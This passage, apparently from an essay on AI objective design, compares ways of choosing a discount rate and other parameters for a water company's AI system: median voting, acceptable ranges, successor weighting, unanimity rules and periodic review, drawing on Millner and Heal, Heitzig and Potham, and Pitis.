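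That example also shows the median's main fault. In a divided group, one person can move the median from one camp's value to the other's, and the result is then the same as if the losing camp had not taken part. If 50 residents want 1% and 50 want 7%, the next resident to answer decides whether $1 million due in 100 years is worth $370,000 or about $1,150 today.

Voting works less well when people vote on whole plans instead of on the parameter. Jackson and Yariv prove that, unless the choice of plans is very limited, majority votes can form a cycle in which plan A beats plan B, B beats C, and C beats A.

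| Plan | Benefits | Score at 0.1 | Score at 0.5 | Score at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 now | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 90 now, 35 in two years | 90.4 | 98.8 | 118.4 |
| C | 85 now, 35 in one year | 88.5 | 102.5 | 116.5 |

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whoever decides the order of the votes can therefore decide which plan wins.

Millner and Heal describe a solution in which each committee votes only on consumption in its own period and anticipates how later committees will vote. In their model, this produces the path that the median member would choose alone. They compare this with committees that add up their members' scores. Suppose the members have δs of 0.5%, 1% and 3%, with weights that give them equal influence when wellbeing is constant. Committees that add up scores know that their successors will abandon their plans, and together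 they act as if δ were the average, 1.5%, while voting gives 1%. Most members prefer the voting result, which also achieves a higher total score than the committees that were trying to maximise it.

### A range most people can accept

The company could also ask residents which rates they would accept and choose one that the largest number accept. Suppose 40 of 100 residents would accept anything from 0 to 2%, 35 would accept 1% to 3%, and 25 would accept 4% to 6%. Then 75 residents would accept any rate from 1% to 2%. This method can reveal agreement that is missed when each person gives only one rate, as it did among the economists, most of whom could accept 2%.

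This method works only if the ranges overlap. If some residents accept only 1% and others only 7%, the company still has no rate that satisfies both groups. The method also rewards residents who pretend to accept only their favourite value, because the company then can't satisfy them with any other. And the winning range may still be wide. If it runs from 1% to 2%, a benefit due in 100 years is worth well over twice as much at the lower rate as at the higher one, so the company would need another rule, such as the median, to choose a rate within the range.

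### Giving weight to successors with other views

Antony Millner has proposed a method that avoids combining the answers. Each chooser keeps her own view but accepts that she or her successors may later hold a different one, and she judges the future by those possible later views as well as her own. Millner and Heal report that all choosers who do this agree on the discount rate for the very distant future, however much they disagree about the near future.

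For example, suppose one chooser has a δ of 1% and another has a δ of 7%, and each expects a 2.5% chance every year of switching to the other's view, or about one switch every 40 years. If they ignore this possibility, they give wellbeing in 100 years weights of 0.370 and 0.001. If they allow for it, the weights are 0.092 and 0.034, equivalent to constant rates of 2.4% and 3.4%. Over longer periods, both rates approach 2.6%. The chooser's starting view matters much less for wellbeing a century away because there are so many chances to change it by then.

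The proposal suits people who are unsure of their own values. It is less useful to someone who thinks δ must be zero because everyone's wellbeing matters equally. She may expect some of her successors to discount the future, just as she may expect some of them to be prejudiced, and see no reason to give either attitude weight in advance. The proposal also makes the chance of switching a parameter that somebody has to choose.

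Millner and Heal also report a result by the economists Feng and Ke, who weaken the unanimity requirement so that a planner has to follow a preference only if everyone in the present and all future generations shares it. This planner can use one constant discount rate and never reverse its plans. But if people also differ in how they value consumption, its δ has to be lower than that of the most patient person alive. Designers who want an AI system to respect every generation's views and keep to its plans may therefore need to make it more patient than anyone they asked.

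### Acting only where the parameter sets agree

An AI system could calculate its plan under several sets of parameters and act only when every set leads to the same action. In Heitzig and Potham's example of a person who sometimes gives the wrong order, the discount factor determines how often the system asks for confirmation. A system that tried several discount factors would detect that its decision depended on a disputed value, and asking once more would be little trouble.

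Most of the water company's decisions are harder. Suppose a repair costs £100,000 now and would prevent £1 million of damage later. At a discount rate of 7%, the repair is worth doing if the damage is less than 34 years away; at 1%, the limit is 231 years. If the system repairs a pipe only when both rates favour it, it will make the same repairs as a system that uses 7%, and the patient residents' views will have no effect.

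A unanimity rule is flawed because it treats inaction as neutral. It gives a veto to whoever prefers things as they are, and Millner and Heal note that almost no public project benefits everyone. The veto can also favour patience. If the company considered a cheap pipe coating that saves money now but causes damage in 100 years, the residents who want a 1% discount rate would block it. The rule is therefore good at preventing actions that are hard to undo, but it does little to prevent neglect.

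Millner and Heal describe a related proposal by Chambers and Echenique, in which the planner considers a range of possible weights for people's views and scores each plan using the weights that make it look worst. Unlike unanimity, this method always ranks the plans, but somebody still has to decide which weights are in the range.

A better use of several parameter sets is to find the decisions that people need to make. The system could carry out the repairs that are worthwhile under every set, drop those that are worthwhile under none, and send the rest to the company with the values at which each decision changes. This is practical only if the range of values is fairly narrow. With discount rates of 1% and 3%, the decision differs only for damage between 78 and 231 years away. Testing even three values for each of the seven parameters in Heitzig and Potham's objective would take 2,187 runs,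 and the more sets the company includes, the fewer decisions will be the same under all of them.

### Reviewing the parameters at set dates

The company's residents and their views will change, whatever rule it uses. A fixed review date would let new residents take part, and would stop a number from staying in use for decades because nobody reviewed it, as Britain's growth forecast did. It would also discourage new managers from changing the rate as soon as they took office.

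The gap between reviews matters because each review can restart the procrastination. Pitis considers an agent that keeps to its plan for a set number of steps and then resets everyone's influence to its starting level. In his example, the agent plays once after each reset. If it resets every day, it plays every day and never works. If it plays once and then works for 30 days, the result is already better than working every day for ever, whatever happens afterwards. The same reasoning suggests that the water company should review its parameters about every ten years rather than every year, and have the system keep track of the time between reviews.

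Pitis prefers a gradual version, in which the influence of earlier views fades a little at each step. He tests it on an agent whose tastes shift over ten steps towards occasional play. With no memory of earlier views, the agent plays for five steps in a row, and its plan scores 2.64 out of a possible 3.20 by its original standards. If it keeps 98% of the old influence at each step, it scores almost 3.20 and still adopts the new pattern, but only after 50 steps of work. Slow fading protects long projects but makes new residents wait longer for their views to count.

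Some decisions are hard to reverse, even if a later review changes the parameters. If the company sells the land under a reservoir, residents who choose a lower discount rate ten years later can't easily get it back. A veto is useful for decisions like this, although it works badly for repairs. The company could sell the land only if the sale is justified under every defensible set of parameters.
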